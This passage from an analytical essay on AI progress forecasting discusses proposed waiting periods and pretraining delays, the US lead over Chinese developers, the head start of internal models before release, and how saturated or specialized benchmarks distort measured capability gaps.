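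Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, ran these measures through a model of AI progress. The table gives the median results from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). For the waiting periods, Lifland assumes that companies apply them throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei wants the law to require the longest waiting period.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
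|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay matters more than that because it interrupts the feedback from one AI model to the next.

Even if the pretraining delay held back all of Anthropic's progress by six weeks, the company would lose less than two ECI points at a pace of 15 points a year, or about 3.5 at twice that pace. Claude Fable 5.2 appears to have taken the lead by six to eight points. The delay could still determine which company is first on a particular date in 2027 if OpenAI or Google releases a strong model in the meantime.

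If Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI didn't, China's lag would shrink very little, because it depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. A slowdown would let Chinese developers narrow the gap only if it covered all the leading American companies.

People disagree about whether the American lead is large enough to allow such a slowdown. Amodei thinks it is large enough for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.

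Gan's model supports the modest version of Amodei's claim. A leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research, which is only 3 points a year in the ECI example above. But the gap shrinks in the meantime, and the follower's compute keeps growing. In Gan's full calibration, a follower that broke an agreed pause on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, while one that broke it after two years would need less than six. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months if it broke the pause on the first day.

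The lag in months is a poor measure during a slowdown because it can grow while the follower is catching up. Suppose the follower starts six months behind, the leader stops improving, and the follower draws level 12 months later, as in Gan's example. The follower has then reached a level that the leader first reached 12 months earlier, so the measured lag has risen from six months to 12 even though the score gap has fallen to zero.

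A falling score gap would be a sign of a real slowdown if the top American companies were also taking longer to beat their own records. Anthropic and OpenAI had been beating theirs about every eight weeks. The slowdown would be real if both took several months and the evaluators who now work inside them confirmed that they were still releasing their best models.

### Models that outsiders can't test

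The available estimates put the head start of internal models over public ones at between one month and three and a half.

| Model | Staff had it by | Customers had it, or an equal, by | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | End of 2025, by Kwa's guess | 5 February 2026 | At least 5 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 23 April (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 8 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 9 June (Claude Fable 5) | 15 weeks |
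| GPT-6 | July 2026, by scaling01's guess | After 1 September | At least 1 month |

One row for Mythos Preview shows that it was eight weeks ahead of the public frontier, and the other shows that Anthropic took 15 weeks to start selling an equally good model. Both figures rely on scaling01's estimate of Mythos Preview's ECI score.

If leading developers always used new models privately for the same few weeks before release, this head start wouldn't affect a forecast of the lag, because it would add the same amount to each year's figure. A growing head start would be more serious, because followers can't distill a model they can't use. Withholding models for longer would slow followers down and lengthen the true lag, but the measured lag would shrink as their public scores caught up with those of the older models still on sale.

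Companies have a strong reason not to keep their best models internal for too long, because they need revenue from those models to pay for the next ones. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes might encourage earlier releases, since it restricts the use of a new model in research but not its sale. Forecasters can track how long companies hold models back by measuring the time between a model's first internal use and its release, when a company discloses both dates.

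Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they can't always share what they see. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

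Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their compute. Those figures would help forecasters detect a feedback loop, but they wouldn't measure how much better the best internal model is than the best public one, which forecasters still need to know to estimate the lag.

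### Saturated tests and specialized models

Even public models become hard to compare when they answer nearly every question on a test correctly. Under the formula behind the ECI, if a test has a slope of 2, a follower one unit behind the leader scores 50% when the leader scores 88%. After both improve by two units, they score 98.2% and 99.8%. The follower is still one unit behind, but the gap in scores has shrunk from 38 percentage points to less than two, which a few mislabelled questions could hide.

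Saturation therefore tends to make followers look closer than they are. It also makes the highest scores less certain, because a model that passes every test could be slightly or far above the level they measure. In the July 2026 table, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro reached nine points above its score but only three below. By September the whole interval was about six points wide, so the problem can ease after an update. Harder tests help if researchers can write them faster than models master them. METR warned that the benchmarks behind its estimate for Anthropic were increasingly saturated. Intervals that stretch further upwards with each new record would suggest that researchers aren't writing harder tests fast enough.

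Specialization could also make the gap harder to measure, and harder tests can't solve that problem. Claude already does better on software engineering than would be expected from its general score, and Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may be competing on price as much as on capability. A single number still summarizes the models fairly well. If the correlation between benchmarks fell clearly below the median of 0.73 that Epoch found, that would show that companies were specializing in different areas. Forecasters would then have to specify which subject their estimate of China's lag covers.
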